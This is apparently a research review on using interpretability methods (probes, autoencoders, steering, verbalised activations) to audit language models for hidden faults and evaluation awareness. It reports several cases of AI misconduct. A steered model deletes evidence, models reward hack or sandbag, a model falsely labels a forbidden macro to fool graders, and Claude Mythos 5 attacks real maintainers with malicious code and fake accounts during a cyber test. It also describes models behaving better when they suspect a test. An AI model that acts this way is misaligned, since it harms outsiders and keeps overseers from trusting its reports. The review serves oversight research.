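
Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a fault planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces than one that developed gradually. Taylor and colleagues point out that a planted fault could also be harder to detect. A model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to reason about it, whereas one that decided to underperform might write its reasoning down, where a monitor could read it.

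One way to find out is to study faults that were not planted to test detectors. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses Chinese models whose developers deliberately trained them to avoid politically sensitive subjects. Qwen3, for example, often gives false answers about the Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally gives correct ones, so it evidently has the information.

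Casademunt and colleagues showed two Qwen models their own answers to 90 questions, presented as another model's work, and asked whether the answers were accurate. This worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model. They also used Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method to train probes on facts unrelated to China. In the smaller model, the probes worked nearly as well as asking the model about its answers, but in the larger one they did worse. Their sparse autoencoder revealed little beyond what was already in the text.

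The probes' success is encouraging because it shows that a signal learned from simple facts can carry over to falsehoods that no researcher planted. However, the researchers had chosen the wording of the training instructions partly by how well the probes did on a few similar questions about China. The test is also easier than many that matter for safety, because people can check a claim about Tiananmen Square in a history book, and the model would check one too when it treated the answer as someone else's. Neither check is possible for a claim about the model's own aims.

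Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) examines reward hacking, another fault that nobody planted. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score by a shortcut, such as copying the answer key, without doing the intended task. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, found a direction associated with reward hacking by comparing average activations on simple, artificial examples of code. The internet passages that activated it most strongly included one about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, which suggests that the direction represents something broader than bad code.

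Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that a language model reading the chain of thought missed, and that they worked well beyond their training data. If so, this is one of the stronger results for internal monitoring. The evidence doesn't justify the word "know" in the title, though, because a signal that accompanies cheating doesn't show that the model recognises what it is doing as cheating.

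Goodfire also found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks. Its examples include models reasoning about hidden tests and reciting solutions from memory, so the rate depends on a broad definition of reward hacking. Goodfire benefits if its probes look useful, which is a reason to want outside replication, especially after what happened to the 96% detection rate for deception.

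Goodfire suggests using the probes to monitor models during training, so that developers can pause runs and repair tasks that invite cheating. Training a model against a detector can make the detector unreliable, because the model may learn to avoid setting it off without behaving any better.

### How many alarms are right

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong most of the time when the fault is rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and 1 case in 1,000 is bad. Among 100,000 cases, 100 are bad and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 good cases, which is 999 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

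$$\frac{99}{99 + 999} \approx 9\%$$

Such a detector could still be very useful, because a reviewer who read only the 1,098 flagged cases would find 99 of the 100 bad ones and could skip almost 99% of the total. But a developer that automatically ended every flagged conversation would cut off about ten harmless ones for every bad one.

The developer would need to cut the false positive rate to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. Confirming a rate that low would take about 3,000 independent harmless cases with no false alarms, according to the formula for clean test records.

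Stricter thresholds also miss more bad cases, sometimes far more. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false statements by AI agents. The probe's ranking accuracy was 0.979, but it caught 57% of bad sessions at a 2% false positive rate and only 19% at a 1% rate. If 1 case in 1,000 were bad, about 2% of its alarms at the 1% rate would be correct. This estimate is optimistic because the 1% rate applies to single turns. If turns were independent, a harmless 20-turn session would set off at least one false alarm about 18% of the time.

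The problem largely disappears when the fault is common. If half of all attempts at a task involve reward hacking, as at the low end of Goodfire's figures, the detector with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate would be right in 99% of its alarms. Nobody knows how common hidden objectives are in whole models. The same detector's alarms would be right about 92% of the time if one model in ten had a hidden objective, but only 9% of the time if one in a thousand did. Trials with planted faults can't show which rate is closer to the truth, because the researchers decide how many of the models are faulty.

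## Internal evidence in audits of frontier models

A developer auditing a model before release has no planted fault to check its findings against. Its researchers have to confirm findings about the model's internals by other means, and those findings are useful only if they add to what the researchers could learn from the model's answers.

### Suppressing the signs of a test

Developers describe a new model and its safety tests in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include tests from mechanistic interpretability. The researchers were worried about their results because the model increasingly said it suspected a test as training went on, and models that say this rarely go on to misbehave. Evaluators could discard the transcripts that mention a test and judge the model on the rest, but this works only if the model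 always says so when it suspects a test.

To look for unspoken suspicion, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle of the network and compared an early snapshot of the model with the final version. On prompts that tempt the model into misconduct, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had grown most. One feature, which they labelled "fake or suspicious content", ranked first on two sets of tests. The same lists also included features for JavaScript code and for colons after field names, so the researchers were picking out the features that fitted their hypothesis. They needed an experiment to show that these features affected behaviour.

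They assembled 14 directions that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten came from the autoencoder. They computed the other four from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activation for "The following is a real scenario" from the activation for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model away from one direction at a time and reran the tests.

| Test | Mentioned a test, without steering | Misbehaved, without steering | Misbehaved, with a direction suppressed |
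|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | at most a few per cent |
| Chances to assist financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one of the invented scenarios, the model learns that a compliance scan is about to expose its misconduct, and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Without steering, it refused to delete the evidence. When the researchers steered it away from the internal direction that represents testing, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that awareness of a test may have contributed to the original refusal, even though the model hadn't mentioned one.

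As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random autoencoder entries at the same strength as the ten they had chosen. The model mentioned tests somewhat less often but never misbehaved, so the misconduct wasn't simply a reaction to being disturbed. The random entries are a looser control for the file-deletion example, because its direction came from a pair of prompts and the researchers had matched the strength only for directions from the autoencoder.

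Comparisons with random directions also can't rule out that a direction for testing overlaps with one for ethical behaviour. That kind of overlap may explain why steering a Qwen model towards "self-awareness" made it more compliant. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility but considers it less likely, because the prompts and the autoencoder entries don't refer to good or bad conduct. This argument is weaker for the entry for "fake or suspicious content", which also makes the model more likely to produce the word "fraud". Suppressing that entry might make the model more trusting in general. That would fit the failures the researchers saw most often, in which the model went along with harmful instructions or a leading scenario rather than pursuing aims of its own.

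They also checked whether the entries matter without steering. They had an earlier snapshot of the model answer each of the 100 invented scenarios ten times, because the final version mentioned tests too often for a statistical analysis. Among the answers that didn't mention a test, the entries' activity predicted misconduct better than chance, but only weakly. Awareness of a test, at least as measured by these entries, explains a small part of why the model misbehaved in some cases and not others.

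### From the steered model to the released one

The experiment shows that Sonnet 4.5's clean record depended partly on internal states connected with testing. It doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves in real use. The 9% figure comes from the most effective of the 14 directions, on scenarios designed to be tempting, and the researchers adjusted the steering strength to get the largest effect that left the model coherent. The figure isn't an upper limit either, because suppressing one direction may leave much of the model's awareness of being tested in place.

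The comparison with an older model is more reassuring. Even with its awareness of tests suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the invented scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage tests without any steering. If Sonnet 4 also behaved better when it suspected a test, the comparison understates the improvement. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4, which suggests that later training improved the model's behaviour as well as making it more aware of tests.

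Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Sonnet 4.5 for deception without looking inside the model, also couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness was partly responsible for its low deception rates. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a commentary on the system card, argued that awareness wasn't the main reason for the improvement, because the model also did better in situations it could easily meet in real use, where it had no way of recognising a test. The steering experiment partly supports both positions and gives a rough idea of how much of the improvement would remain without evaluation awareness.

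Anthropic suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles, and it found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its evaluators. But this effect would still make the model look safer in tests than it is. Anthropic also concedes in the system card that a perfect understanding of the model's behaviour in contrived tests wouldn't be enough to predict its behaviour in the real world.

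To validate the steering method, researchers need a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know. Hua, a researcher working on a similar project, described training model organisms that act differently in evaluations. Researchers can then check whether suppressing the model's awareness of being tested brings out the behaviour they planted for real use. They couldn't do this with Sonnet 4.5, because they didn't know what it would have done in real scenarios.

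The effect may also vary between models. Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that evaluation awareness has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. By Santos-Grueiro's bound, a model with that much information about its situation could behave very differently in tests and in use, but Sonnet 5 apparently mostly doesn't. An evaluator couldn't have learned this from the internal representations alone.

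### Turning an activation into a description

Researchers have to suspect a particular property before they can steer against its direction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a method for describing an activation in words without choosing a property in advance. They developed it at Anthropic and used it on models the company was preparing to release.

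They start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a prompt in which the activation takes the place of a token, and writes a short text about it. The other copy, the reconstructor, receives only the text and has to rebuild the activation. If the text leaves out something important, the reconstructor will tend to get the activation wrong. For an activation $h$, a text $z$ and a reconstruction $R(z)$, training tries to minimise the average of

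$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights to reduce this error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes it more likely to write the kinds of text that led to good reconstructions.

Plain copies of the model write nonsense at first, since they have never received an activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They showed Opus passages of text and asked it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. This training makes the descriptions readable, but the verbaliser starts by imitating Claude's guesses about what goes on inside a language model.

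The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation. Suppose the activations are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Their average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and guessing it gives a squared error of 0.5 each time. If the reconstructor produces $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.2, 0.8)$, the squared error is 0.08 each time, so the fraction explained is $1 - 0.08/0.5 = 0.84$. The real systems scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training on summaries and later reached 0.6 to 0.8.

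A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the description is true, or even that it means what it appears to mean. The two copies could in principle develop a private code that carried the information in odd word choices or the order of the sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

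### Unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers gave the model a scenario in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In one transcript, the model declined and did not mention a test in its written reasoning. But the verbaliser's descriptions of the model's activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

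Nobody can check directly whether the model believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to make a model more or less suspicious and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses, generated a description for each, and had another model look for references to a test. They flagged the transcript if at least one description contained such a reference.

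They first compared tests with real use. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. The model explicitly mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail evaluation.

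Then they steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested. The share of flagged transcripts rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried. Finally, they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on every evaluation, though some of the falls were too small to distinguish from chance.

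These checks make it hard to dismiss the descriptions as invention, but it is uncertain how much more often the method flags evaluations than real use. It flagged two of 50 transcripts from real use, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with only slightly more than 5% of its transcripts flagged may therefore not differ from ordinary programming work. Small errors also add up because the method searches 50 descriptions per transcript. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, these mistakes alone would cause about 5% of transcripts to be flagged.

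Another weakness of the steering check is that it shows only that the verbaliser can detect a direction for testing when researchers add one to an activation. If the verbaliser mentions testing when nothing has been added, its words may not reflect a belief. Some descriptions of ordinary activations may instead reflect recognition of a format. One described a task as consistent with a well-known programming benchmark, which a model could represent without expecting anyone to judge its conduct.

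The method can also miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested. On the blackmail evaluation, the model voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the method flagged, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the part where the model discussed the test. Even descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions, and caution that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

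### Plausible descriptions that are false

Some of the descriptions contain claims that anyone can check against the text the model was reading, and many of those claims are wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser got the theme right but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about themes were generally more accurate than claims about specifics, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. Further training improved the reconstructions but didn't make false claims noticeably less common.

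The claims that matter for an audit are about what the model is thinking, and there is no text to check them against. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might infer something that the model under study hadn't. Suppose an activation represents an AI assistant, an affair and a threat of replacement. The verbaliser could conclude that the scenario is a test, as could a reader who knows about safety research, whether or not the model under study had concluded this. A linear probe is less likely to add such an inference because it only computes a weighted sum.

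Researchers can deal with the problem by using the descriptions as leads and looking for evidence elsewhere. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had decided, long before it answered, that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. They searched the data and found such examples, so the conclusion no longer depended on the descriptions.

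In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model had to use the tool, but it reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The internal evidence made this look less like deliberate concealment. The descriptions did refer to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, and they suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. A separate method, which traces how features inside the network contribute to an output, also indicated that the model had given more weight to its own earlier answer than to the tool's.

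The researchers can also edit a description, rebuild an activation from each version and steer the model with the difference between them. In a toy experiment, they asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a note in its prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. It usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the resulting difference, it gave odd numbers more often than when they steered in a random direction. This is causal evidence for the description. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and they had trouble reproducing it through the public version of the model.

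### The hidden objective without the training data

Marks and colleagues' auditing game did not settle whether investigators could find a model's hidden objective by looking inside the model, or whether they needed the training documents that revealed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the same model again, with an AI agent as the investigator. They trained a natural language autoencoder for the model on general text that contained none of those documents.

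Agents that could talk to the model and read the descriptions sometimes found the root cause without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to show one of its planted habits, adding chocolate to a recipe, and then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text revealed individual habits, including the one about chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. These results are better evidence for internal methods than the original game provided.

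The scoring rules somewhat favored the new method. An agent succeeded if it showed that the model knew its habits exploited documented flaws in reward models, and the researchers had added a rule to give credit for internal evidence of that knowledge. An agent that could only talk to the model would have had to get it to admit this knowledge, which it had been trained to conceal. The descriptions didn't significantly increase the number of habits agents discovered. When agents could search only the part of the training data containing the documents, they did well without the descriptions, which were almost a distraction.

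The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined. A verbaliser trained on activations from just before the middle of the network produced text mentioning reward models, but one trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through did not. Researchers can tell which layer gave the right answer when the objective was planted, but an auditor of a new model would have to try several layers and might not know which answer to trust.

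### Misconduct during cybersecurity tests

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people and organisations during a UK AISI test of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected outsiders. UK AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

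Before the release, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 in its system card as roughly comparable to the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 in behavioural tests. The incident therefore let investigators study a failure that people had no reason to expect from Anthropic's assessment.

The transcripts showed what the model did, but its beliefs were less clear. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute didn't yet know when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. If it thought the maintainer was simulated, the attack would look more like a factual mistake than a willingness to harm someone.

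Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, made progress on this without using the model's internals. They placed the model in simulated versions of the original test, read its reasoning and asked it questions about the scope of the task. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

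The replays therefore weakened the excuse that the model didn't know the target was real. They can't show whether the invalid justification caused the attack or merely accompanied it. A direct question may also prompt the model to consider something it hadn't considered while working. For internal evidence, researchers could look for a representation of the target as real before the model writes its justification, then strengthen or suppress that representation and measure how often the model attacks.

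Evaluators can't assume that a model will behave better when it suspects a test. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, making a situation seem more real made misconduct more common. But for Mythos 5, belief in a simulation may have made misconduct more likely by making an attack seem harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

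The incident also led to a dispute about why newer models behaved better in the same kind of scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of the test explains the improvement. Behaviour alone may not resolve this, but suppressing that awareness in the newer models, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, would be a natural way to test the two explanations.

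Anthropic also discovered four other incidents through transcripts, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a set the scan had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents as serious.

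Natural language autoencoders would need far too much compute for a search of that size. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so 50 descriptions for every transcript would come to about 12 trillion tokens. Probes that need less compute could cover more, but searching for public web addresses is a much more direct way to find out whether a model reached the internet.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after these incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blamed operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in earlier system cards, but it learned from the models' conduct how much damage the faults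 could lead to when a containment measure failed.

Internal evidence has contributed more to explaining misconduct that researchers had already noticed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from the training of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its instructions prohibited macros, which are short programs that automate a task, but it used one anyway and added a label stating that it hadn't. A reader of the script could see both the violation and the false label. The descriptions of the model's activations presented the label as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work, a motive that its written output never mentioned. *Section 4a*, a summary of that model's system card, reports that internal representations of rule-breaking and concealment were regularly active during such actions, even when the written reasoning gave no sign of them.

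Whether a model breaks a rule knowingly or by accident can affect the remedy. Clearer instructions might be enough to fix an accidental violation. But if the model represents the action as forbidden and hides it, the developer also has to ask what else it hides and whether its training rewards concealment. A representation of rule-breaking could, however, be active because the model is processing a rule it has just broken, just as refusing a phishing request activates a representation of phishing. To show intent, researchers would need to find the representation before the violation and show that it affects what the model does next.

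### Reading awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2

By November 2026, Anthropic was regularly using interpretability tools in its audits. cheema describes how the system card for Mythos 5.2 produced its figure of 43% for evaluation awareness. An investigator used these tools to review each transcript, and a judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score from 2 to 5 meant the evidence was weak, or the model's representation of a test wasn't connected to anything it did. A score of 6 or more meant the readings linked awareness to a concrete choice.

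However, a judge who finds such a link in the readings hasn't shown that the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. Suppose references to a test appear in the readings just before the model declines to delete some files. The judge might give the transcript a 7 even if the model would have declined anyway. To find out whether the awareness mattered, the researchers would have to suppress it and run the scenario again.

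Anthropic ran that experiment on Sonnet 4.5, so readers of that model's card can estimate roughly how much its clean record depended on awareness. Running the same experiment on Mythos 5.2 would help supply the estimate that cheema found missing.

### Who can examine the model

Anthropic trained these models, examined them, chose which findings to publish and had a commercial interest in releasing the models. That doesn't make the findings wrong. The steering results made its own model look worse, and a company that wanted only to reassure people could have left them out. However, readers can't tell how many other leads the researchers followed without success, so they can't judge from a handful of well-explained transcripts whether the method works usually or only occasionally.

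Outside evaluators seldom have the access they would need to check a developer's internal measurements. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, evaluated Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research before the model's release. METR (2026) used the same kind of interface that customers use, along with some information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. For the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR wider access, including to transcripts and to employees, who could share confidential information. That lets METR check the company's account of events, but repeating an internal measurement also requires access to the model's activations.

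Some reviewers have only the published documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that card with earlier ones and with those of OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable the cards were, but didn't evaluate the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment was still low. However, a commentator who relies on the card can't detect a mistake in the measurements behind it.

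Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have published their training code and versions of the method for popular open models, so outsiders can at least test the method. The main stage of training for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 powerful processors. An independent group could afford that, and could plant beliefs in an open model to find out how often the descriptions are right. The results would help readers interpret a description of Claude's activations, although the error rate might differ for a much larger model.

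### When several methods agree

A defender of these audits can accept all this and still hold that the audits should change an evaluator's mind, because the case for unspoken awareness in Sonnet 4.5 rested on several findings. Entries for fake content became more active during training, and their ordinary activity weakly predicted misconduct. Suppressing them changed what the model did, and suppressing random entries didn't have the same effect.

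Anthropic also found signs of unspoken awareness in the model's outputs, by exaggerating the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor. For every possible next token, the researchers calculated

$$\text{amplified score} = \text{new} + \alpha\,(\text{new} - \text{old})$$

If the new model gives a token a score of 2 and the old model gives it 1, the amplified score with $\alpha = 1$ is 3. The amplified model mentioned tests more often and earlier, including in a scenario where the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 hadn't mentioned one. This method doesn't use the autoencoder, so a mislabelled entry couldn't have produced the result.

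An evaluator who saw no misconduct in 100 scenarios might have concluded that the failure rate on similar ones was below about 3%. With one direction suppressed, the rate was 8% or 9%. Even without knowing exactly what that direction represents, the evaluator can see that the 3% limit shouldn't be applied to situations in which the model is less suspicious. The sensible response is to build more realistic tests and to rely less on the existing ones until the new ones are ready.

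Agreement between the methods is less helpful when they find nothing. Anthropic found no entries related to deception or secrecy among those that changed most during Sonnet 4.5's training, but it acknowledges that this doesn't rule out deception. An autoencoder may have no entry for the relevant concept, and a verbaliser may be reading the wrong layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to put it into words, in which case the verbaliser might miss it too.

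A decision to release a model depends heavily on such negative findings. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company supports this with its alignment assessment, its experience with earlier models and an analysis of how it trained the current ones. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

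## What the wider interpretability programme can supply

A developer that releases a model is relying on claims that the model has no hidden objective, secret trigger or disposition to deceive. A detector can't establish such claims by itself, because it tests only for faults that someone has thought of and may miss even those.

Mechanistic interpretability began with a more ambitious aim. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the long-term agenda of Anthropic's interpretability team as fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how these interact to produce behaviour. With a complete account, an evaluator could check that no component or combination of components would produce the fault, whereas detectors offer no comparable reason to believe that a fault is absent.

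Researchers can show that a model is faulty by finding one bad mechanism, but however many harmless mechanisms they find, they can't show that it is safe without ruling out harm from the parts they don't understand. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score is above 3. Researchers understand the main mechanism behind the score and can show that it contributes at least 5 on every harmful request. Other parts of the network, which they don't understand, also affect the score. If researchers can prove that these parts never lower the score by more than 1.5, it stays at 3.5 or above on harmful requests, and the model refuses every one. But if they have only seen that limit hold on the requests they tested, the other parts might lower the score by 9 on an untested harmful request, causing the model to comply.

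Partial understanding can therefore support a claim that something is absent from a model, but only if researchers can put limits on what the unexplained parts might do. For language models, those parts have been large. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated the damage from replacing a model's activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. The model then usually predicted text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

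### Proofs about a small transformer

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed how understanding a network can help prove facts about it. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single layer, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. For each model $M$, they wanted to prove a statement of the form

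$$\Pr\big[M(t_1,t_2,t_3,t_4) = \max(t_1,t_2,t_3,t_4)\big] \ge b$$

where every input is equally likely. The simplest proof is to run the model on all the inputs. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but it takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and becomes impractical for longer lists.

To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models choose the largest number. The attention part gives each number a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each increase of one. It then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. In the list 12, 30, 49, 50, the 50 gets about 77% of the weight. In 49, 49, 49, 50, it gets only 53%, so lists like this are the hardest.

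Because the models work this way, Gross and colleagues could prove that a model that is right on certain simplified lists must also be right on more complicated ones. To cover the list 12, 30, 49, 50, for example, they only had to check lists that combine 50 with one of the other three numbers. They could shorten the proof further because the weights hardly depend on which number comes last.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Numbers left unexplained |
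|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Check simplified lists | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Also use the pattern in the weights | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |

The last column gives an estimate of how many separate numbers someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour fully if the explanation used in the proof were correct. Without an explanation, they would need a score for each of 64 possible answers to each of 16.8 million inputs, or $2^{30}$ numbers. Checking simplified lists reduces this to about 16,000 and makes the proof about four million times shorter.

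The shorter proofs also establish less. The average model gets about 13,000 lists wrong, but a proof of 95.3% accuracy shows only that it gets at most 790,000 wrong. If the proof were about refusing harmful requests, an evaluator would want a much lower limit on errors.

The bounds loosen because researchers have to assume the worst about everything they haven't explained. Suppose 100 unexplained parts of a network each raise or lower a score by 0.1. If their effects are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1 in either direction. But a researcher who can't prove that they cancel has to allow for a total of 10. If the model gives the right answer as long as the total stays below 3, it will almost always be right, but the proof will fail.

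Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified each of the matrices that determine the attention weights. The individual errors were small, but their worst possible combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error, so the proof established nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors cancel. A more capable prover, human or machine, wouldn't help if no short proof exists.

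Even so, the method is a demanding test of an explanation. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for models that fitted the simplified account more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for comparing mechanistic explanations, regardless of how researchers found them. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to networks that had learned an abstract form of multiplication, and its new explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier explanations did. The method also eases the problem that several explanations can fit the same network, because a valid proof of a model's accuracy holds whether or not the explanation behind it is the only one.

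### How far the proofs have scaled

Gross and colleagues studied transformers with attention but no MLPs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a network with an MLP. The network adds two numbers on a clock with 59 hours, so 50 + 20 gives 11. Earlier researchers had described the MLP's inputs and outputs. They had confirmed what it did by running it on every possible input, which doesn't explain how it works.

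Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together approximate an integral, the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes something like one thin rectangle of that area. For inputs $a$ and $b$, a possible answer $c$ and a frequency $k$, the integral is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\Big[\cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\big)\Big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum, so the correct answer gets the highest score. With this explanation, Yip and colleagues could limit the MLP's error on all inputs without running them. They warn that leaving an MLP unexplained gives an attacker a lot of room to change a model's behaviour and makes strong guarantees difficult.

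The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, has since studied estimates that don't assume the worst. Such estimates can be very useful for rare events. For example, if a quantity follows the standard normal distribution, a formula gives the chance that it exceeds 5 as about one in 3.5 million. It would typically take millions of random samples to see this happen once.

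Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, do something similar for a whole network. They start from a known distribution of inputs and use the weights to calculate how the averages, variances and more complicated statistics of the activations change from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method was more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computing, in some cases by a factor of over 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

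This is promising because ruling out very rare failures by sampling takes many trials. But these networks were untrained, with random weights. A hidden trigger is a very specific structure that training puts into the weights, and approximate statistics might leave it out.

These methods are a long way from proving that a language model is safe. They also require exact definitions of success and of the possible inputs. "The largest of four numbers" is easy to define, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmful answer or of everything a user might ask.

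### Whether complex systems can be reduced to mechanisms

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers need a reliable way to examine models internally before they become much more powerful. He compared the goal to an MRI scan and hoped to reach it within five to ten years. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI, reports that Anthropic aimed to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

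In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott think that this effort misunderstands what kind of thing a neural network is. They see a network as more like the weather than a clock. Meteorologists forecast rain without following every molecule, and psychologists explain decisions without tracing every neuron. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to an account short enough for a person to grasp. Such an account would also leave out unusual cases, where many of the dangers lie.

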